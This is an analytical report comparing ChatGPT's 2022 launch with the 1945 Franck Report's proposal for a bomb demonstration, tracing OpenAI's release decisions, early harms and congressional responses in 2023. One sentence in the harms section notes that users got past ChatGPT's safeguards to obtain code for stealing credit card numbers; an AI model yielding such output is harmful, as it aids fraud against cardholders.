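# ChatGPT's release as an unplanned public demonstration, and its effect on AI policy in 2023

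## What the Franck scientists proposed, and AI policy before ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022, and over the following year governments held hearings on AI, convened a summit and wrote new rules. These events can be compared with a proposal from June 1945, when seven scientists on the American atomic bomb project asked their government to demonstrate the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before using it on anyone. They hoped that governments that had seen the weapon would agree to control it. The demonstration never took place. ChatGPT showed a huge audience a new technology without a catastrophe, but OpenAI had not planned the release as a warning and asked governments for nothing in return. How much of the effect of a planned demonstration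 can an unplanned one have?

In this report, a demonstration is an event that lets an audience see for itself what a technology can do, without a disaster. In a staged demonstration, which is what the scientists of 1945 had in mind, a sponsor arranges the event to convince a chosen audience of a chosen point. Hands-on experience means using a system oneself and choosing what to ask it, as a senator does when asking a chatbot at home to draft a letter. Curated evidence covers demonstrations, test results, briefings and reports that somebody else has selected and presented, such as three prepared examples that an engineer runs while a senator watches.

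Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code on request. A general-purpose model, which many texts from 2023 call a "foundation model", is one that people can use for many tasks.

### The argument of the Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago had finished most of its share of the work on the bomb, and some of its scientists had begun to think about the postwar world. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on nuclear policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, briefed the staff on this the next day, and according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics* the briefing set the Chicago scientists to work. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and a refugee from Germany, chaired a committee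 of seven. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report, and the other members included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg.

In *The Franck Report* of 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began with secrecy, which they did not think could last. British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, French physicists could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Cornering the world's uranium would not help either, because Czechoslovakia had old deposits outside Western control and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, very likely had large reserves of its own.

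The committee thought that building more bombs than anyone else would do little to protect the United States, because no other kind of warfare gave such an advantage to the side that struck first. An enemy could plant bombs in the major cities ahead of time and explode them together. A country able to use ten tons of atomic explosives in a surprise attack could hope to destroy industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or more, and American industry was concentrated in a few dense urban areas. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could see was to disperse the country's cities and factories across its territory. Its members admitted that the difficulties were staggering, and they raised the idea to show the consequences of failing to reach an agreement.

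The remaining option was an international agreement. The committee assumed that every great power would want one, since all of them, including the Soviet Union, had reason to dread nuclear war. It thought "only lack of mutual trust" could prevent it. The way the world first learned of the bomb therefore mattered a great deal, because a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished.

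Military censors later inked out a blunter version of this worry, the committee's fear that other nations would come to regard the United States as a "nascent Germany". Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, made out the sentence on a copy in the US National Archives, but is not fully certain of the word "nascent".

The Franck scientists therefore proposed that the United States explode a bomb in the desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, which in June 1945 meant the wartime alliance against the Axis. It could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." At the same time, it would offer to give up the weapon and join other countries in supervising it. In the archival original, the United States declares itself ready to renounce the bomb, with no condition stated. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), an edited text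 that circulated after the war, makes the offer conditional on other nations joining in and accepting effective controls. The difference matters because a country making a conditional offer doesn't have to trust the others as much, which gives them less reason to trust it in return.

Under the committee's proposal, the United States might still use the bomb against Japan after the demonstration if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a named area. The committee also did not think a demonstration could replace enforcement. It sketched ways to ration uranium ore among countries or account for every pound mined, and insisted that an agreement on paper would not be enough without real controls.

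Part of the Franck Report's reasoning is at odds with its reputation as a plea for a demonstration. Franck and his colleagues warned that without an agreement the arms race would be fully under way no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. Other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) If the prospects for control looked poor, the committee thought even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake, because it would be better for rivals to enter the race reluctantly, without definite knowledge that "the thing does work".

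The committee gave a counter-argument to that too. Without a demonstration, the public might not pay for further development, enough information might leak to start the race anyway, and continued secrecy would create distrust. By the committee's own account, then, a demonstration was a gamble. It would give future partners in an agreement and future competitors the same information, and whether it helped depended on how quickly an agreement followed.

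### Compton's objections and the Scientific Panel

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a cover note, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes. He complained that the committee had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb would probably save, and had overlooked that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what to expect in the next one.

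The second complaint is the central one. Compton agreed that the world needed a warning but doubted that a harmless explosion could provide it. Without a military demonstration, he wrote, it might be impossible to convince people that lasting security would require national sacrifices.

Nobody knows whether Stimson ever read the report, but his assistant George Harrison summarised its basic arguments for him on 26 June, and Compton urged him to study it despite having doubts of his own (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). By then the decision had become firmer. Stimson's office had asked a Scientific Panel of four physicists about first use, and on 16 June they replied that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations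 on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*). The Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June.

The Panel's answer is a weaker rebuttal than it looks, because it addressed a different proposal. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies to help prepare for control after the war. *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) points out that the Panel instead considered a demonstration for the Japanese government, and judged the idea by whether it would produce a surrender. A demonstration could easily fail to produce a surrender and still help prepare for postwar control.

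The Panel did consider the post-war question. Its members advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and they leaned towards colleagues who thought that military use would itself improve international prospects. Although they recommended using the bomb, they ended by disclaiming any special competence in political or military problems. They may also have disagreed among themselves. Ernest Lawrence, one of the four members, wrote that August that Oppenheimer had argued hardest that a demonstration would not be compelling unless it destroyed a city.

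Opinion among the Chicago scientists was more mixed than either document suggests. In July 1945 Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported how 150 of them had voted on five options:

| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
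| Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 11% |
| Keep everything secret and not use the bomb in this war | 2% |

More than four in five chose an option that included the word "demonstration", but those options were quite different. The most popular was a military act on Japanese soil, and only the one chosen by 11% comes close to what Franck's committee had put first.

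Yoshida and von Hippel consider how a demonstration would have worked in practice for a Japanese audience, and say that similar practicalities would have applied to an allied one. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have been brilliant but brief, with the fireball's light peaking at about 1.5 seconds and dropping to a tenth of that by about 8 seconds. Few officials would have happened to be looking, and nothing would have remained to inspect the next day. A forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have made a better site, because the blast would have left felled and burnt trees across an area some 3 kilometres wide. Given Stalin's paranoia, they doubt that a demonstration and an offer of control would have headed off the arms race.

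### Bikini, 1946

A partial test of the idea came in July 1946, when the United States exploded two atomic bombs among more than ninety target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It invited journalists and two observers from each country on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which was then discussing international control, so two Soviet observers watched. The documents in the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) show that the explosions worked badly as persuasion.

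The first bomb missed its aiming point by several thousand feet. It sank five ships and damaged about forty, but the reporters, some 20 miles away, were too far off to feel the shock wave and treated it as close to a dud. A secret military evaluation, however, concluded that radiation would have killed everyone aboard ships within a mile. The second bomb contaminated the target fleet so heavily that inspectors still could not safely linger aboard four days later, and most of that danger was also invisible. Simon Peter Alexandrov, a Soviet observer in charge of uranium for his country's bomb project, told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were "not afraid".

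Film of the tests reached people beyond the observers who had attended. Time magazine reported that delegates at the Paris peace talks left a screening in silence, and that a Belgrade newspaper took the screening as a threat and complained of "atomic diplomacy".

The Bikini tests show how much the impression an explosion leaves depends on where the audience stands, what it can check, and what it believes the host wants. They are an imperfect test of the Franck proposal, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already been bombed, the Navy mainly wanted to learn what atomic bombs do to warships, and the United States was still making more bombs.

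### A checklist for demonstrations

Six features were central to the Franck proposal. Each can be turned into a question about any later demonstration of a powerful technology, and the Bikini tests provide a second case for comparison.

| Point | Question | Franck proposal, 1945 | Bikini tests, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's intent | What did the people behind it want? | Agreement on international control | Data on damage to warships; for some officials, diplomatic leverage |
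| Audience | Who was supposed to see it? | Representatives of all the allied nations | Invited observers from eleven countries, members of Congress, the press |
| Staging | Who chose the setting and the moment? | The US government: a desert or barren island, before any military use | The US military: a Pacific lagoon, a year after two cities |
| Harm | What damage did it do? | None intended | 167 islanders displaced; task force personnel exposed to radiation |
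| Ease of verification | Could the audience check what it saw? | Yes for the explosion, by eyewitnesses | Yes for the blast; hardly at all for the radiation |
| Political offer | What did the sponsor put on the table? | Renunciation of the bomb and joint supervision | Nothing tied to the tests, though talks on control were under way |

These points conflict. Compton's objection was, in effect, that a demonstration that hurts nobody may also frighten nobody. Verification has a drawback too, because the proof that persuades a future partner also shows a future rival that the weapon can be built. The political offer was supposed to outweigh these problems. Without it, by the committee's own reasoning, an early demonstration would mostly start an arms race.

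### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda, whether or not anyone staged it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to the political scientist John Kingdon, who used it in 1984 for the push that a problem often needs before people in government attend to it. Kingdon's list was loose, including crises and disasters but also a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's personal experience.

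Thomas Birkland, who has studied policy after disasters, narrowed the definition in 1997 to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal possible future harm to an identifiable place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. He has since argued that Kingdon's original idea was too broad. An official who tries a chatbot at home and comes away alarmed easily fits Kingdon's description. Under Birkland's definition, one would also have to identify the harm the event revealed and who it could affect.

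In both versions, a focusing event may lead to no new law. Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have any effect. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings in the United States as an example of events that draw a surge of attention but seldom change policy. Their example of an event that did change policy is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They also cite research finding that one-off events tend not to open a window for change, and that change comes more often from accumulated experience of a problem.

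Policy attention means talk and proposals, such as hearings, speeches and introduced bills. It is worth separating from binding rules, because a year can produce a great deal of attention and very few rules.

### AI policy in November 2022

Governments had begun working on AI policy before ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and placed heavy duties on uses it classed as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. For an ordinary chatbot, it required little more than making sure people knew they were talking to a machine. In November 2022 the EU's member states and the European Parliament were still working out their positions, and the Act did not become law until 2024.

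Before ChatGPT's release, the US government's AI policy consisted mostly of principles. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which listed five protections that people should have against automated systems but did not require anyone to provide them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, was finishing a framework for managing AI risks that Congress had ordered. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and companies could choose whether to follow it.

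The American measure with legal force was a set of export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department, citing national security, restricted the export to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, three Chinese agencies issued binding regulations on "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers had to label certain kinds of output and verify their users' identities. The regulations took effect in January 2023, and rules specifically for generative AI followed that summer.

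Legislators' interest was rising too. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2023) reports that 2% of federal AI bills in the United States became law in 2021 and 10% in 2022, and that 35% of state AI bills passed in 2022. A few bills can change the federal percentage a lot, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend, but Congress was already passing some AI laws. The same chapter reports that in 2022 British legislators discussed the risks of automation and Japanese legislators discussed the protection of human rights.

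The European draft, the NIST framework and the Chinese regulations all existed, at least on paper, before ChatGPT's release, so the launch can at most have changed their content or pace. It had more room to affect what existing policy left out. The European draft and the White House principles dealt with how people used AI, and the Chinese rules with what the software produced. Only the chip controls tried to limit how capable AI systems could become, and they applied to another country's systems.

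## The launch of ChatGPT: how far it was unplanned and harmless

OpenAI already had a better model when it released ChatGPT. Around August 2022, it had finished training GPT-4, its newest large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI's president and cofounder, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that once the staff had used GPT-4, they could see only flaws in its predecessor. OpenAI had also been paying about 200 people to test the chatbot, and the need to pay them gave little reason to think the public would want it.

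### The decision to release

Brockman was blunter in February 2023, when he told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to Forbes, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They returned to the chatbot in November, after the specialised tools had failed to catch on within the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity elsewhere.

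Altman announced ChatGPT ten days after the decision to ship it, according to Lenny's Newsletter, which interviewed the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) produced, Turley said that the approaching holidays served as a deadline. The team could have trained a better model with two more weeks, but wanted feedback sooner. It left out conversation history, although it expected users to want it. It had planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5" and shortened the name roughly the night before launch.

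OpenAI had still not decided that night whether to launch, according to Mark Chen, its research chief. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, had asked the chatbot ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, said in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic." According to Teo (2023) in *ChatGPT just turned one*, Fedus later pointed out that Meta had pulled its chatbot Galactica shortly before the launch because it produced false information.

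People involved have given several reasons for going ahead anyway. Brockman wanted practice at serving a language model to the public before GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it wanted feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman pushed for the launch to beat rivals, despite staff concerns that the chatbot wasn't ready. These reasons could all be true, and none of them involves alerting governments or the public to a danger.

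The staff called the release a "low-key research preview" and seem to have meant it. An earlier Atlantic article, which Willison (2023) quotes, reported that many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch. One employee told the magazine about a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and Brockman announced a million users within five days. According to Tech Policy Press, the magazine's reporters had interviewed ten current and former employees, so the general picture doesn't come from the company's publicity, though the betting pool story comes from one person's memory.

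OpenAI's board seems to have been equally unprepared. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). The Daily Journal reports that two years later, in cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, jurors watched a video deposition in which she said the directors had heard about the launch through social media. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

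Both witnesses had taken sides. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Zilis works for a Musk company and has four children with Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the case was not about whether the board had known of ChatGPT, and the two witnesses' accounts agree. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were themselves directors, so the directors who had not known were those from outside the company, whose job was to oversee it.

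### What was new to the user

Very little of the technology was new. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since 2020, and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, since January 2022. Both were available through an API, an interface that lets programmers build a model into their own software, and OpenAI had not pitched either to the general public. In interviews for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said ChatGPT did not differ much from these models on standard tests of ability.

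The difference came from further training. OpenAI started with GPT-3.5 and trained it on sample conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. It then generated several replies to the same message, had trainers rank them, and used the rankings to build a second model that predicted which replies people would prefer. Over several rounds, it adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scored highly. OpenAI had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT. For ChatGPT it added the conversations, which Fedus said had a larger effect than the team expected.

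The launch post compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, then went along with the idea as make-believe.

ChatGPT made language models much easier for newcomers to use. It was free, ran in a web browser and needed no programming. Users could say what was wrong with a poor answer and try again, whereas earlier models had required more careful wording of the request. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) suggest that one reason ChatGPT caused much more public discussion than DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, is that more jobs involve writing than drawing.

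As a demonstration, ChatGPT was already out of date when OpenAI released it. It showed the public roughly what programmers had been able to use for most of a year. OpenAI kept its newer model, GPT-4, inside the company until March 2023, so an official who judged the state of AI by trying ChatGPT in December 2022 would have underestimated what OpenAI had. The Franck committee, by contrast, wanted to explode the actual bomb in front of its audience.

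### Uptake

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, came from outside OpenAI. Teo attributes it to Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Analysts at the bank UBS wrote in February 2023 that they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. OpenAI's own numbers after the first week mostly count weekly users. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, collects them into a series.

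| Period | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million users | OpenAI (Brockman) |
| First two months | Over 100 million people visiting the website | Similarweb's estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | 300 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 400 million weekly users | OpenAI |
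| October 2025 | 800 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users | OpenAI |

The two figures of 100 million measure different things, so the match between them does not mean that ChatGPT stopped growing for most of 2023. Similarweb's estimate includes everyone who looked at the site once out of curiosity, while OpenAI's figure covers only people who used ChatGPT in a given week. The one-time visitors still matter when judging ChatGPT as a demonstration, because a single evening with the chatbot could change someone's mind about AI.

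OpenAI's staff took days to believe how popular ChatGPT was. Turley remembers wondering on the first day whether the dashboard was broken, and being sure on the third that the craze would die off. By the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. At the company's Christmas party, Altman still expected interest to fade, according to Andrew Mayne, who hosts the OpenAI podcast. The company ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and its login system was a serious bottleneck. The site often went down, and visitors then saw a short computer-written poem about the outage.

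### Policy or accident

OpenAI misjudged the reaction to ChatGPT, but the release followed a company policy. In the launch post, OpenAI called it the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. The idea is to release a system before it is perfect, watch how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next, more capable one. OpenAI said its experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes code, had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. It asked users to report harmful answers and risks it hadn't thought of, and ran a contest for the best feedback with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

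Altman gave the policy a political purpose in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, was OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) He argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. Releasing a series of increasingly powerful models, he said, would let people, policymakers and institutions experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and give them time to adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

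This comes close to what Franck's committee had hoped for, with hands-on experience in place of an explosion in the desert. The Atlantic's *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), a profile of Altman, describes ChatGPT as "a way of serving notice". But Altman's essay and the profile came out after ChatGPT had become famous. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote about learning from users and didn't mention governments. Altman may have been thinking about educating policymakers in November 2022, but nothing from that month shows that this influenced the decision to launch.

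Rauchfleisch and colleagues instead call the launch "carefully staged" and compare such events to Apple's keynote presentations. They consider it a media event, a term the communication scholars Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz use for an occasion arranged to interrupt routine and gather a mass audience. They point to the coordinated announcements across blogs, news media and social platforms, and to ChatGPT's release on a free web page, whereas earlier models had arrived through technical papers and restricted access.

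OpenAI did decide to let anybody try the model on a web page without paying or writing code, and that decision produced the public experiment that followed. The case that the launch was a staged event is much weaker. VentureBeat (2023) describes the announcement as a low-key surprise, made while AI researchers were busy with a large conference in New Orleans and trading rumours about GPT-4. According to The Verge, the publicity consisted of one blog post and one tweet from Altman. If OpenAI had been preparing a spectacle, it would probably have told its safety staff and made sure that people could log in. Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied what the public wrote on Twitter after the launch, which can't show how OpenAI had prepared for it.

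The staff's account also deserves some suspicion. A surprise hit makes an appealing story, the phrase "low-key research preview" ended up on laptop stickers, and several of the best details come from the company's own podcast more than two years later. But the core of the account has earlier sources. The launch post itself used the modest wording, and Heaven's interviews took place within about three months of the launch.

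Altman used the launch to say where he thought AI was going. In his announcement thread he called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and predicted that talking to computers would be a big deal. He also set out three stages for the technology, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 recounts in *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026): assistants that talk with people, then tools that do work for them, and eventually systems that discover new knowledge. The launch resembled a staged demonstration in having a sponsor with a message, but it had no chosen audience and hardly any staging. The release was planned, but the scale of the event and its political effects were not.

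### Harms in the first months

OpenAI expected little harm because it thought little in the release was new. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team had not seen ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use. Before the launch, staff and some outside groups tried to get ChatGPT to produce unwanted output, and found only the kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. Schulman's main worry was that it made things up. Limited tests suggested that it did so somewhat less than other models, and the team considered that good enough.

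ChatGPT's unreliability was apparent immediately. In the first week of December, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked it basic questions about information security and got answers that were mostly plausible but wrong. He warned that users couldn't spot an error unless they already knew the answer. On 10 December Altman himself tweeted that ChatGPT was good enough at some things "to create a misleading impression of greatness", and that nobody should rely on it for anything important.

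People relied on it anyway. Students used it to cheat, which alarmed teachers, and in January 2023 a leading AI conference banned its use in papers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In June a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In March 2023 a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline, and later said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Other users got around the safeguards and obtained outputs such as code for stealing credit card numbers.

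None of this was a disaster, so the launch still counts as a demonstration in the sense used here. But it did some harm, whereas the Franck committee's explosion was supposed to do none. OpenAI expected some damage, published a list of known faults and counted on users to find the rest. Some of the harm therefore fell on people who had not agreed to the risk, such as the client of a lawyer who trusted a chatbot.

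Most of the harms occurred because the tool was unreliable. A fine for invented citations gives people a reason to check a chatbot's work, but much less reason to worry about a far more capable system that makes fewer mistakes. Compton's doubt that a harmless explosion could serve as a warning applies here too, because the visible harms were so unlike the dangers that concerned some AI researchers.

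A few observers did see ChatGPT as a warning about where AI was heading. Musk called it "scary good" and thought dangerously strong AI was not far off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, described it as a "wake-up call". Both had followed AI for years and could see how quickly it had improved, unlike people using a language model for the first time.

### The commercial race

After ChatGPT's release, companies entered their own version of the arms race that the Franck committee had feared. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI. In February Microsoft brought out a chatbot for its search engine Bing, and Google announced one called Bard. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was showing its own chatbot, Claude. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and a wave of office software came out with chatbots built in. By the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release,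 Meta and Amazon had joined in, and Teo was describing an "arms race" among the technology giants. Funding for AI start-ups held up while start-up funding in general declined.

The comparison with the bomb is wrong about what rivals learned. In 1945, other countries did not know whether a bomb could be built. Several AI companies already had capable language models in 2022, some had chatbots that they were holding back, and OpenAI had published its training method. ChatGPT's release showed them the demand, since a plain text box in front of a year-old model could attract millions of people in a week. Companies worried that releasing a chatbot would embarrass them could now also lose by waiting.

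If The Atlantic is right that Altman wanted to get ahead of competitors, OpenAI was already racing them before the launch, and ChatGPT was a result of the race as well as a cause. The launch then made the race faster and much more public. Agarwal told Heaven in early 2023 that the stakes were a lot higher than six months before, because companies were putting language models into search engines, where people expect facts, and a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper suggesting that the release had pushed competitors into cutting corners.

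It is hard to say how much danger this added. Competition did not remove all restraint, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about six months after training it, and the company learned things about misuse from earlier releases that it could not have learned from tests alone. But faster releases leave governments less time to respond. Altman had claimed that time to respond was one of the benefits of iterative deployment, so the race worked against his justification for the policy. The race was probably the most serious drawback of the launch, though no user of ChatGPT would have noticed it.

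### Comparison with the Franck proposal

On the six-point checklist, the launch resembles the proposal of 1945 mainly in how easily people could test what they saw.

| Point | ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Does it match the Franck proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's intent | User feedback, practice before GPT-4, a lead over competitors | No |
| Audience | Anyone online where OpenAI offered the service; no invited governments | Partly |
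| Staging | A free web page, a blog post and a short thread on Twitter | No |
| Harm | No disaster; cheating, invented citations, a data leak, a faster commercial race | Partly |
| Ease of verification | Easy for the chatbot's abilities; hard for its errors and for unreleased models | Largely |
| Political offer | None | No |

ChatGPT arguably let people verify its abilities better than the proposed desert demonstration of the atomic bomb would have. Delegates would have seen one explosion, at a distance, arranged by the country that owned the bomb. ChatGPT users could ask anything, as often as they liked, including questions OpenAI had not prepared for, which made the chatbot hard to dismiss as a trick. But they could not easily check whether a fluent answer was true, much as observers of the nuclear tests at Bikini could see the blast but not the radiation.

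ChatGPT's audience was larger than any that Franck's committee imagined, but less useful for starting international negotiations. Allied representatives could have reported to their governments and begun talks. ChatGPT's users tried it individually and for their own reasons, and those who held public office had nobody to negotiate with. OpenAI did not offer the service in China, whose agreement an international bargain on AI would most obviously need.

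The largest difference is that OpenAI made no political offer at the launch and asked only for feedback, whereas much of the committee's case depended on such an offer. OpenAI could not have renounced AI on behalf of the United States, but it could have attached conditions to its own work, for example by promising to delay GPT-4 if other companies delayed their models.

OpenAI came closer to making a conditional offer four years later, on 30 November 2026, when it published an essay by Altman and Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the essay, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than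 give up human control over the future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment. It had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which hurt its competitive position, and it wanted the standards to be shared. The Franck Report's conditional offer raised the same problem, because a company that stops alone can't be sure the others will stop too.

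In a post marking the anniversary, Altman called the ChatGPT of 2022 a "bumbling preview". He said that he was excited about the next four years, but with more reservations than before, and that progress had to come with limits that keep people in control. He also reposted his three predictions from launch day. 新智元 reports that he added that he would not know how to write such a list for the next four years.

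## Congress in 2023: hearings, forums and bills

Some members of Congress tried ChatGPT within weeks of its release and said so publicly. On 25 January 2023 Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read the House a short speech written by ChatGPT in support of a joint AI research centre with Israel. According to *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story that his office republished, he asked for 100 words and had to refine the request several times. About a dozen colleagues were on the floor, and he bet that none of them could tell that a chatbot had written the speech.

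In the same week Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution urging Congress to focus on AI. Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) reports that he told ChatGPT it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution, and that it produced 168 words. He also had it write the opening of a newspaper article in which he called for an agency to regulate AI. On 8 March Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened a House hearing on AI with a general statement about its promise and risks. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (2023) records that she ended by revealing that ChatGPT had written every word up to that point.

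These were partly stunts, and they are weak evidence that using ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. Auchincloss was reintroducing an existing bill, and Lieu has a degree in computer science. Both already cared about the subject and demonstrated the chatbot to get their colleagues' attention. Auchincloss said he wanted to avoid a repeat of social media, which had grown faster than Congress could react.

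ChatGPT surprised even Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had gone back to university to study machine learning. "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT," he said in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023), adding that he was probably better informed than most. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, argued in the same article that lawmakers had to use AI themselves to regulate it.

Congressional staff tested ChatGPT more systematically than members did. In testimony titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Clocker (2024), a senior House administrator, describes a trial that began in April 2023 with over 200 staffers from about 150 offices. They got free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and in return reported regularly on what worked and what failed. They used it to proofread, summarise reports, and draft memos and letters to constituents. Many praised it for saving time, but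 staffers also found that it was unreliable on legislative text and court cases and had trouble capturing a member's voice.

In June the House's chief administrative officer restricted offices to the paid version, for "research and evaluation only", according to a memo obtained by Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Lieu objected, telling FedScoop that if the tool was not a security threat, each office should use it as it saw fit. The House mostly learned that ChatGPT was handy for routine writing and needed checking, as any large employer would have.

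### Altman's briefings and the Capitol dinner

In 2021, OpenAI sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers the image generator DALL·E. Sam Altman took over this work after ChatGPT's release, and by early June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). At an off-the-record breakfast in January, he previewed GPT-4 for a few legislators, about two months before the public could use it.

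The largest of these events was a dinner at the Capitol on 15 May. Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted 60 House members, and Altman spent two and a half hours demonstrating ChatGPT and answering questions. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. Lieu found the answers convincing and remembered chuckles and raised eyebrows. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quotes another person in the room as saying that members were "riveted".

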